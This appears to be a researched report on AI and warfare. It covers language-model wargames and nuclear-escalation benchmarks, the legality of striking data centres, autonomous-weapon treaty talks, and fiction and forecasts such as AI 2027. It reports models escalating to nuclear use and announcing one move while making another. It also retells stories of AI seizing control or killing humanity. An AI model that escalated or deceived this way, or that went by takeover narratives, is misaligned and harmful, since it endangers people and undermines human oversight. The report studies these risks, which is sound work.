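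*Breaking Defense* reports on another tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, about uncrewed ships and aircraft operating near China's. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. They reasoned that a collision is less likely if the American drone is programmed to keep its distance, whatever the Chinese drone does.

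### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play national leaders in a crisis. In an influential early experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model control eight invented countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

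Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led rival nuclear powers through a crisis, choosing moves simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one thing and do another. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In 20 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. A model threatened a full-scale nuclear attack in 16 games, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw.

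The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had picked a lesser step, but the game replaced it with a more extreme one, because Payne had built in random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other two models, mostly by holding back, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in them, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look much safer.

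Some of this aggression may have come from the design of the game. Every game had a winner, and some leaders' instructions included a statement that this opportunity might not come again. League and Dawson (2026) ran a small test of this explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

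League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their game differed from Payne's in both the aims and the free choice of moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They also warn that running the same model a thousand times won't remove its biases. In Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical record.

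Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which put single questions to eight American and Chinese models. They took 151 situations written by specialists and changed the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 questions, then asked each model every question five times. When asked how far to escalate, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model.

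These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His games averaged about 16 turns with two decisions each, or about 31 decisions per game. If a model had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, about 47% of such games would include nuclear use. To reach 95%, the chance would have to be about 9% per decision, so the gap between the studies is closer to 2% versus 9% than to 2% versus 95%. Decisions in a real crisis aren't independent, but even a rare recommendation to use nuclear weapons matters if someone asks a model for advice often enough.

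The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, but a change that depends on language is harder to justify. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same invented crisis and the same earlier moves, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues report.

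The benchmark's multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. The researchers also had no answers from human experts for comparison. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an invented US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. It used models from 2024 or before, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

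These experiments are evidence about the danger that officers or ministers under pressure will follow bad advice from a model, much as the soldiers in Kuwait trusted the Patriot's classification. To measure that danger, researchers would need to put people and models in the same game and see how often the people overruled the advice. The danger from weapons that fire themselves is different, and none of the experiments involved such a weapon. The software in a Ukrainian attack drone is a small image-recognition program on a cheap chip, and it isn't able to evaluate whether to start a war. A language model that recommends a nuclear strike has no means of launching one, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to launch.

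## What the law of war allows

Governments that attack data centres or use autonomous weapons have to follow two bodies of international law. The United Nations Charter governs when a state may use force. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how states fight, and it binds both sides equally, whichever one started the war. An army that is lawfully defending its country can therefore still commit a war crime, for example by deliberately bombing a civilian building.

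### The test for a lawful target

Under the law of war, the only objects an army may attack are military objectives. All other objects are civilian. The definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't, but lawyers treat the definition as binding on every state by custom. The Red Cross published a report on the definition, *The Concept of Military Objective under International Humanitarian Law* (2026), on 1 December.

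An object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (meaning intended future use). Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Damage to the enemy's economy or morale doesn't count. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt explains that civilian infrastructure never qualifies by nature, because a warehouse or power plant has no inherent military character. Arguments about data centres are therefore mostly about use and purpose.

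| What the data centre does | Does it contribute to military action? | Would destroying it give a military advantage? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs military AI | Yes, through its present use | Usually, though lawyers disagree about backups | Military objective |
| Serves civilians and the military together | Yes, even if the military share is small | The same | Military objective, but harm to civilians may still rule out an attack |
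| Trains commercial models that an army might use later | Only if there is good evidence of planned military use; some lawyers accept less | Mainly before the model is finished and copied | Civilian without such evidence |

Data centres that run military AI are the easiest case. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. Disabling the computers behind such a system would slow the enemy's attacks, which is a clear military advantage. But a data centre is a lawful target only while the military uses it or plans to. If the army moves its software elsewhere for good, the building becomes civilian again. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* concludes that, for the same reason, an enemy can't lawfully attack a data centre merely because engineers trained a military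 model there before the war.

Suppose an army can run its targeting software at any of three sites. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that destroying one site might then bring no definite advantage, so the site would remain civilian. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that backups make no difference to a site's status. The Just Security analysis of the Amazon strikes treats the site as a military objective, but one whose small military value justifies only a little harm to civilians. This last view seems the most workable, because an attacker rarely knows how many backups the enemy has.

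### Shared buildings and whole companies

If one rack of servers in a building runs military software, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective, even if the other racks serve shops and hospitals. On a campus of separate buildings, only those in military use qualify. Schmitt compares such a campus to a fuel depot where the army uses some of the tanks. He also holds the minority view that the rest of a single building stays civilian if an attacker can hit only the military part. Few missile strikes on a data centre would meet that condition, because fire and smoke spread easily.

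An attacker needs evidence about the particular building, whatever contracts its owner holds. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but this doesn't make every Amazon building a target. Iran ignored this rule on 31 March 2026, when its state media named at least a dozen American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech. Ukraine has come close to the same mistake in its campaign of 21 strikes on the Russian online retailer Wildberries. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* warns that justifying such a campaign by the taxes the company pays, or by the pressure its collapse would cause, treats the whole company as a military objective. Likewise, evidence against one Yandex data centre would not have justified Ukraine's attacks on the other two.

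### Training a model the army might want

Commercial training is the hardest case, and the closest to what a government would face if it feared a rival's AI. Suppose a company is training a general-purpose model that could help plan military operations, but the army doesn't use the data centre. An attacker would have to rely on the data centre's purpose, meaning its intended future use. Under Schmitt's standard, the attacker would need evidence good enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the data centre for war, not just that it could.

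Alcala and Nasu think a data centre may qualify as a lawful target before any military use, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. They add that nobody should presume a data centre to be a target, and that the commander has to judge the facts in good faith. Even so, their reading could expose almost every large AI campus to attack in a war, since all of them have such computers. Schmitt's standard gives commercial sites much more protection.

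A signed contract to supply the finished model to the army next month would probably satisfy Schmitt, if the attacker knew which building was training it. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told security agencies to adapt the best commercial AI, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't concern any particular building. Once engineers have copied the finished model elsewhere, bombing the place where they trained it won't take it away from the army. The attacker could still hope to delay the next model, but would need evidence that the army planned to use that one as well.

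The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most countries. Its definition includes objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Most states and legal scholars think the connection between revenue and fighting is too remote to make these objects military objectives. If an enemy adopted the American definition, it could argue that the data centres of a profitable AI industry help finance the armed forces. The United States would have a lot to lose from that argument because it has the largest AI companies.

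### The reasons the attackers gave

The Revolutionary Guards justified the strikes by claiming that Amazon supported the US military. Iranian state television also said they were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. This can't be a lawful reason, because an attacker has to identify a building's role before bombing it. When in doubt, it has to presume the building is civilian.

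Just Security found no public evidence that any military was using the three damaged sites. Pentagon contractors generally have to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. Running AI models in the Gulf would be more plausible than storing military data there, because a nearby data centre can answer requests faster. Just Security reaches no final verdict because the facts aren't public. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Just Security's caution is fairer on a strict view of the evidence, though Iran has offered little to suggest it knew of any military use.

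Iran's enemies also attacked data centres. Georgia Tech notes that on 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, cites reports of strikes on at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. A site where the Guards did military work would easily qualify as a lawful target, but a bank's data centre would qualify only if it also served the armed forces.

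Russia and Ukraine usually describe the power grids, ports and warehouses they strike as military targets, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* observes. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said during attacks on Ukraine's power stations that Russia hits targets it believes are "associated with the military complex", according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. President Zelensky said the Wildberries warehouses supplied parts for drones, which would be a good legal reason to strike them if it is true.

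Russia's and Ukraine's remarks about data centres are less helpful to their legal case. The Russian phrase "digital detox" describes an effect on the public, and Zelensky's "We hit back" describes retaliation. Additional Protocol I forbids both countries from attacking civilian objects in reprisal. Ukraine therefore needed evidence of military use at each site, whatever Russia had done to Ukrainian data centres.

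Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine both countries' justifications. According to ANNA News, a Russian war-news outlet, they think Ukraine's strikes may have broken the law because Ukraine didn't confirm that the sites had a military use. ANNA News is partisan and concentrates on Ukraine, but the same objection would apply to Russian strikes without such evidence. Governments don't have to publish their intelligence, so a strike can be lawful without public proof, but outsiders then can't check whether it was.

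### Whether lost services and data count as harm

Even when a data centre is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether an attack breaks this rule depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how the attack turned out.

In a hypothetical example, a missile would destroy 500 servers that run an army's targeting software and 9,500 servers in the same building that serve civilian customers. It would also erase a city's property records and interrupt a hospital's systems, and planners expect the interruption to cause three deaths. The United States and Israel hold one of the two main views on how to treat the civilian contents of a military target, and the Red Cross holds the other.

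| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Three patients die | Counts | Counts |
| 9,500 civilian servers destroyed | Doesn't count, as they are part of the target | Counts, if the attacker could identify them |
| Property records erased | Doesn't count | Depends on whether data is an "object" |
| Residents can't order food for two days | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

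Lawyers agree that inconvenience alone does not count as harm. For example, people in Dubai losing access to their bank accounts would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether a system's failure can count as harm when nobody is hurt and nothing is broken.

The law protects civilian "objects", and CCDCOE's *Cyber operations against computer data* explains that specialists disagree about whether data is one. Those who say it isn't point out that the drafters of the 1977 treaty had visible, tangible things in mind. Their opponents reply that losing a land registry can hurt people far more than losing the drives that held it. The dispute matters less for missiles than for hacking, because a missile destroys the drives too, and the Red Cross would count the drives as objects. The Red Cross also wants states to improve protection for civilian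 data centres, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

Proportionality requires attackers to consider only the harm they can foresee, which is a practical weakness because cloud companies rarely disclose what each building hosts, partly to keep hackers out. A commander might therefore sincerely expect a strike to interrupt some websites when it would shut down a hospital. The law does require the commander to do everything feasible to find out what the building hosts, and to choose a less harmful method if it would work as well. That might mean a cyberattack that cuts off only the military's access, or a strike at night when few engineers are at work. The engineers remain civilians even when their building is a target, so the commander has to count any expected deaths among them. They would lose that protection while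 taking a direct part in the fighting, and UNIDIR leaves open whether running a shared data centre could ever amount to that.

### What defenders owe their own civilians

A country that expects to be attacked must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control, which can include keeping military computing away from civilian computing. Just Security describes three ways to do this. An army can avoid shared data centres, as South Korea did with its merged military data centre, so North Korea's hack of it didn't affect civilian services. An army can also buy its own self-contained data centres, such as the modules Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can choose one that doesn't hold hospital or bank data.

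The word "feasible" gives governments a lot of discretion. Israel argues that the big technology companies offer computing that it couldn't otherwise get. A separate AI data centre could also cost billions of dollars and stand partly idle in peacetime. UNIDIR says it is still unclear whether the duty requires physically separate buildings, and how the host country, the military customer and the company should divide the work of meeting it. A company may run one country's military software in a neutral country, whose citizens would then bear some of the risk.

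Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, stress that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once a war begins. By then, moving military work out of a building shared with civilian users takes time and spare capacity. A defender's failure to separate military from civilian work doesn't release the attacker from its own duties, so the attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians the defender put at risk.

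### A peacetime strike on a rival's AI project

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also use force when an attack is imminent. The traditional standard for this comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

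A training run falls far short of this standard, because the model is unfinished and its owner may never decide to attack anyone. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. But the Council didn't impose sanctions, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. In June 2025 the United States justified its strikes on Iran's nuclear sites to the Council as collective self-defence with Israel. Governments evidently still want a legal justification, but those that felt threatened enough have attacked despite the rule.

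Some lawyers would let a state act in its last window of opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is months away. Supporters of threatening sabotage could argue that the start of fully autonomous AI research is such a window. But the lawyers' argument assumes that the enemy has already decided to attack, and a country may want superintelligence without having decided to attack anyone. Governments would have to change the law considerably to accept Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for dominance could itself be an act of war. Any country that disliked a rival's technology could then use the same argument.

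The UN Charter's ban on threats of force creates a further problem for MAIM. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A state that publicly listed the missile strikes it would carry out against a rival's AI project could therefore break the Charter even if it never launched one. The law is less clear on MAIM's milder steps, such as spying and covert sabotage. International law has no general ban on spying, but covert sabotage may count as force if it destroys equipment, as Stuxnet did.

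A country that joined MIRI's proposed treaty would consent to strikes on its territory under stated conditions, which would greatly improve the attacker's legal position. The treaty couldn't remove the UN Charter's protection from North Korea or any other country that stayed out. The Security Council could authorise a strike on such a country, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions, so it will never authorise one on an American or Chinese project.

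An attacker would also have to comply with the law of war, because the first strike would start an armed conflict. The target would be a commercial training site in a country at peace, so it would be very hard to show that the site contributed to military action.

### The rules that already bind autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the ordinary law of war covers them. Those who plan an attack must check that the target is lawful, limit the harm to civilians and cancel the attack if circumstances change. Truth Hounds (2026), a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, examined strikes in which the target could move before impact and the attacker couldn't check, redirect or cancel the weapon after launch. Its legal analysis centred on that lack of control. The problem is small for a drone flying to a data centre, which can't move, but much larger for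 one that searches a town for soldiers. Software that reliably recognises civilians and turns the drone away might reduce the problem.

Additional Protocol I also requires its members to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States has its own review under Directive 3000.09. Under the 2023 text, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve any non-exempt autonomous weapon before development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. The weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get new instructions. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. A president can change the directive without any other country's consent, as Trump's order to rewrite it shows.

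The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. Armies could use the remaining weapons only for a limited time, in a limited area, where there are no civilians, and with a person able to intervene. They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. That rule would bar them from ever choosing a data centre as a target, because a data centre can become a military objective only through its location, use or purpose, which a camera can't reliably detect.

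### The talks in Geneva and New York

Diplomats have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus. A five-day conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

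Russia and the United States were the main opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia argued that existing law already covers them, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) also lists Israel as an opponent.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that early in the week a clear majority at the conference backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The conference instead told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027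 and 2028. Members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, and any one of them can block a binding instrument. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted it.

UN General Assembly resolutions can't be vetoed, but they aren't binding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it joined Russia and Israel in opposing a similar resolution, which passed in committee by 156 votes to 5. The International Committee of the Red Cross says its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued for human control in a Security Council debate in late November 2026.

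Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to write it outside the Geneva talks. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Each treaty took little more than a year to negotiate, while the experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to produce a text that may not be binding.

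## How fictional and imagined scenarios compare

In November 2017, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons showed diplomats in Geneva "Slaughterbots", a film of under eight minutes in which tiny drones massacre politicians and students. Russell and others made it to win support for a ban. For decades, Hollywood had been making films about computers that start wars, mainly to sell tickets. More recently, forecasters have written detailed AI scenarios that they hope will prove accurate. Implausibility defeats the purpose of such a forecast, though a film can be implausible and still win support or sell tickets.

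### Computers in charge of the missiles

In "Colossus: The Forbin Project" (1970), from a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. The government seals the computer inside a mountain with its own reactor so that no enemy can tamper with it. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, and the two machines start to communicate. When the governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile. Engineers later try to overload Colossus and secretly disarm its missiles, but both attempts fail, partly because the mountain keeps them out too. A bunker around a real AI project could also keep its owner out, but the owner could still cut off the electricity, cooling and spare parts that a real data centre needs from outside.

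"WarGames" (1983) begins with a drill in which more than a fifth of American missile officers don't turn their launch keys, so the air force replaces them with a computer. A teenage hacker reaches the computer by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer shows its operators a Soviet attack that isn't happening, then tries to launch the missiles itself. The general in charge can't unplug it, because the equipment in the silos is designed to launch if it loses contact, on the assumption that an enemy has destroyed his headquarters. The Soviet Union later built a partly similar system, Perimeter, which reportedly entered service in 1985. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, it could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, who would still have to decide whether to launch.

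In "The Terminator" (1984), a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots after the survivors. The 1991 sequel, in which the heroes blow up the laboratory developing Skynet's technology, is probably the best-known film about a physical attack on an AI project. In the third film, from 2003, the war happens anyway, because Skynet is now software on computers all over the world and there is no central building to destroy. In reality too, bombing can't remove a finished model that its owner has already copied. But today's largest models need racks of AI chips, so they couldn't run on home computers as Skynet does.

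In all of these films, the danger is a machine that acts against its makers. Paul Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations that robots building and launching other robots were not "in the cards anytime in the near future". He said a person is always involved at some level, and that autonomy changes where that person is involved.

### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In the film "Slaughterbots", a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians on Capitol Hill and students in British lecture halls. The drones never turn against their owners. They pick out students who had shared certain political posts, according to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, which reported that the film had more than three million views.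 *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* identifies earlier versions of the idea in Stanisław Lem's novel "The Invincible" and a 2016 episode of the television series "Black Mirror".

A month later, Scharre, who worked at the think tank CNAS, accepted in IEEE Spectrum that the technology existed but called the film "very much science fiction" (extract in CNAS, 2017). He objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes in full. Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Nearly nine years later, there is enough evidence to judge most of their disagreements.

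Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell told Breaking Defense that anyone could already build a working prototype, so mass production was the remaining barrier, and he wanted a treaty to keep it in place. That barrier has since largely gone. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* describes how Russia and Ukraine modify shop-bought quadcopters on an industrial scale. Most have pilots. A typical one carries a 3D-printed harness with a light sensor, and the pilot drops the bomb by switching on the drone's lamp. Scharre was right about the purpose, since governments buy these drones mainly to fight armies. But anyone who wanted to kill civilians could now buy from the same suppliers.

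Nobody is known to have built the film's drone. A writer for Lawfare estimated that its computer, sensors and cameras would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube, and that $10 million would be enough to put the weapon into production. Choussat (2026) argues that the necessary technology mostly exists already, citing fist-sized scouting drones, Russia's self-targeting V2U and small drones that hunt mosquitoes. But these are three different machines. The V2U is closer in size to a large model aeroplane, and a mosquito hunter carries no explosive. Combining them would still take engineering work, but probably not a scientific breakthrough.

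**Defences.** Scharre thought the film was wrong to assume that nothing could stop such drones. He told Breaking Defense that "bullets work pretty well", that reflective tape can fool some recognition software, and that people invest more in countermeasures as a threat grows. As he predicted, Ukraine and Russia have since invested in nets, jammers and interceptor drones. But short-range drones have killed or injured thousands of Ukrainian civilians, which supports Russell's doubt that such measures could protect a whole population. Jamming would also help less against the film's drones, which don't need a radio link.

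**Keeping weapons from terrorists.** Scharre rejected the assumption that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, although he conceded that terrorists could already get the basic technology. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes Russell and his colleagues, who wrote that an arms race would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain, to unrestrained groups. Armed groups have gained a lot of power from drones since then. They mostly buy civilian models or get military ones from a friendly government, as the Houthis in Yemen did from Iran, rather than steal them from armies. No terrorist group is known to have used a weapon that picks out people by itself.

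Scharre thought terrorists probably couldn't carry out large coordinated attacks. Within weeks, someone sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and others used three remote-controlled boats to attack a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. Scharre mentioned both attacks in his last reply and correctly predicted more like them. In October 2023, explosive drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed 89 people, according to the health ministry. No group claimed responsibility. Two days later, Hamas opened its attack on Israel by dropping explosives from drones onto cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border.

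These attacks were far smaller than the ones Russell and his colleagues feared, and the drones in Syria flew by satellite navigation to a target that someone had entered beforehand. According to War on the Rocks, Tegmark imagined a million killer drones leaving the back of a single lorry. The Black Hornet 3, a scouting drone that several armies use, weighs 33 grams. A million of them would weigh 33 tonnes without explosives, so two large lorries could just about carry them. Range and preparation are greater obstacles than weight. The Black Hornet flies for about 25 minutes and two kilometres, so the lorries would have to park close to the victims, and somebody would have to charge, program and release a million drones without attracting attention. Ukraine reportedly needed more than a year to prepare its raid with 117 drones launched from lorries.

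Russell and his colleagues wrote that the historical record contradicts Scharre's claim that a ban on autonomous weapons would be ineffective or counterproductive. Governments still haven't agreed on a ban, so its effects remain untested.

In February 2018 Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react (CNAS, 2018). This describes the dispute well and explains why neither side won outright. A war between states, which the film does not depict, led governments to build millions of small killing drones.

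### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, 2025) is a month-by-month prediction of how AI might develop. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. It has two endings, and in the one Kokotajlo and his co-authors first thought most plausible, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

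In the story, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model in February 2027, and the US president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan. By August, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres as a last resort. In October, some OpenBrain researchers and executives argue against a slowdown. They say that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably require such strikes, which they consider extreme and unlikely. Nobody bombs a data centre in this ending.

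China's main site in the story stands beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and by August 2027 it holds more than half of the country's AI computing capacity. Concentrating the capacity there protects the project from hackers but would make a single missile attack far more damaging. The reactors might deter an attacker because Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on targets near a nuclear power station if those attacks could release radiation, but the United States hasn't joined the protocol.

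Most of these events are set in 2027, so they can't yet count as wrong. The comparison so far is as follows.

| Subject | In the scenario | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI | From mid-2026 the government merges the country's AI research and gathers its chips at one site | No sign of this |
| Sabotage | The US attacks DeepCent's computers in February 2027 | No publicly known case of a state sabotaging a rival's training run |
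| Strikes on data centres | The Pentagon draws up plans in August 2027 | No known American plan, but Iran, Russia and Ukraine have struck data centres in ordinary wars |
| Taiwan | Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion in mid-2026 | No blockade or invasion; private discussions unknown |

The idea of striking Chinese data centres reached public debate about a year earlier than in the story. In a report CNAS published in September 2026, Jacob Stokes suggested that the US government should, in some circumstances, consider attacking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AI with human-level general ability, even before China had finished building the AI. Stokes also wanted officials to weigh the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the proposal "widely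 criticized as reckless". The proposal counts modestly in the scenario's favour, though a think tank's suggestion isn't a Pentagon plan, and any such plan would be secret.

Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, discussed the opposite attack in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He wrote that if everyone could see that America was on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider striking American data centres, though the same situation might also lead to a deal.

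### How the forecasters graded themselves

The title of *AI 2027* misled many readers about when its authors expected human-level AI. The scenario describes the single year they thought most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

They have since checked their predictions more carefully than most forecasters do. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but models had improved more slowly than predicted on a leading test of programming. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

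By August the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation. They judged the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", to be less accurate. They still found it reasonable that China would have 12% of the world's AI computing capacity, as in the story, and lag by about six months. But they thought they would have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the story.

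The forecasters therefore predicted technology fairly well and a government's response to it less well. Sabotage, air strikes and an invasion of Taiwan all depend on government decisions, so accurate revenue forecasts are not evidence that a president would order a cyberattack.

### A sequel in which attacks on compute keep the peace

In July 2026 the same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which they call a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 but keep building computers in the meantime. If the deal collapsed, each could race much faster than before.

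Under the proposed remedy, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would keep running only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from America. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that if one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the locations would allow either side to do this "bloodlessly" and without starting a world war.

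Iran's strikes on Amazon are the closest real test of that hope, because they also hit American data centres in other countries. They didn't start a new war, but Iran and America were already at war, and local banks lost service. For the plan to work, Mongolia and Canada would have to accept foreign missiles landing on their territory, and the sites must not hold anything that people there rely on. The "continue" messages seem the more promising half of the plan, because stopping them doesn't require a missile. The group estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like the whole plan happens.

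### The invented attacks beside the real ones

| Case | Who decides | What is hit | Weapon | Speed | Scale | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Colossus" | The computer | A Soviet oil complex and missile silos | Nuclear missiles | Minutes | Thousands killed | The computer rules the world |
| "WarGames" | A computer, after a hacker sets it off | Nothing | Nuclear missiles, never launched | A few days | Nobody killed | The computer gives up |
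| "The Terminator" | The computer | Cities, then survivors | Nuclear missiles, then robots | Minutes, then decades | Billions killed | People eventually win |
| "Slaughterbots" | Unknown people choose a type of victim and drones find them | Politicians and students | Palm-sized autonomous drones | Minutes | Massacres in several places | Nobody knows who did it |
| *AI 2027*, first ending | Governments, later an AI | A Chinese AI project, later humanity | Cyberattacks, later germs and drones | Hours, for the last attack | Almost everyone killed | The AI takes over |
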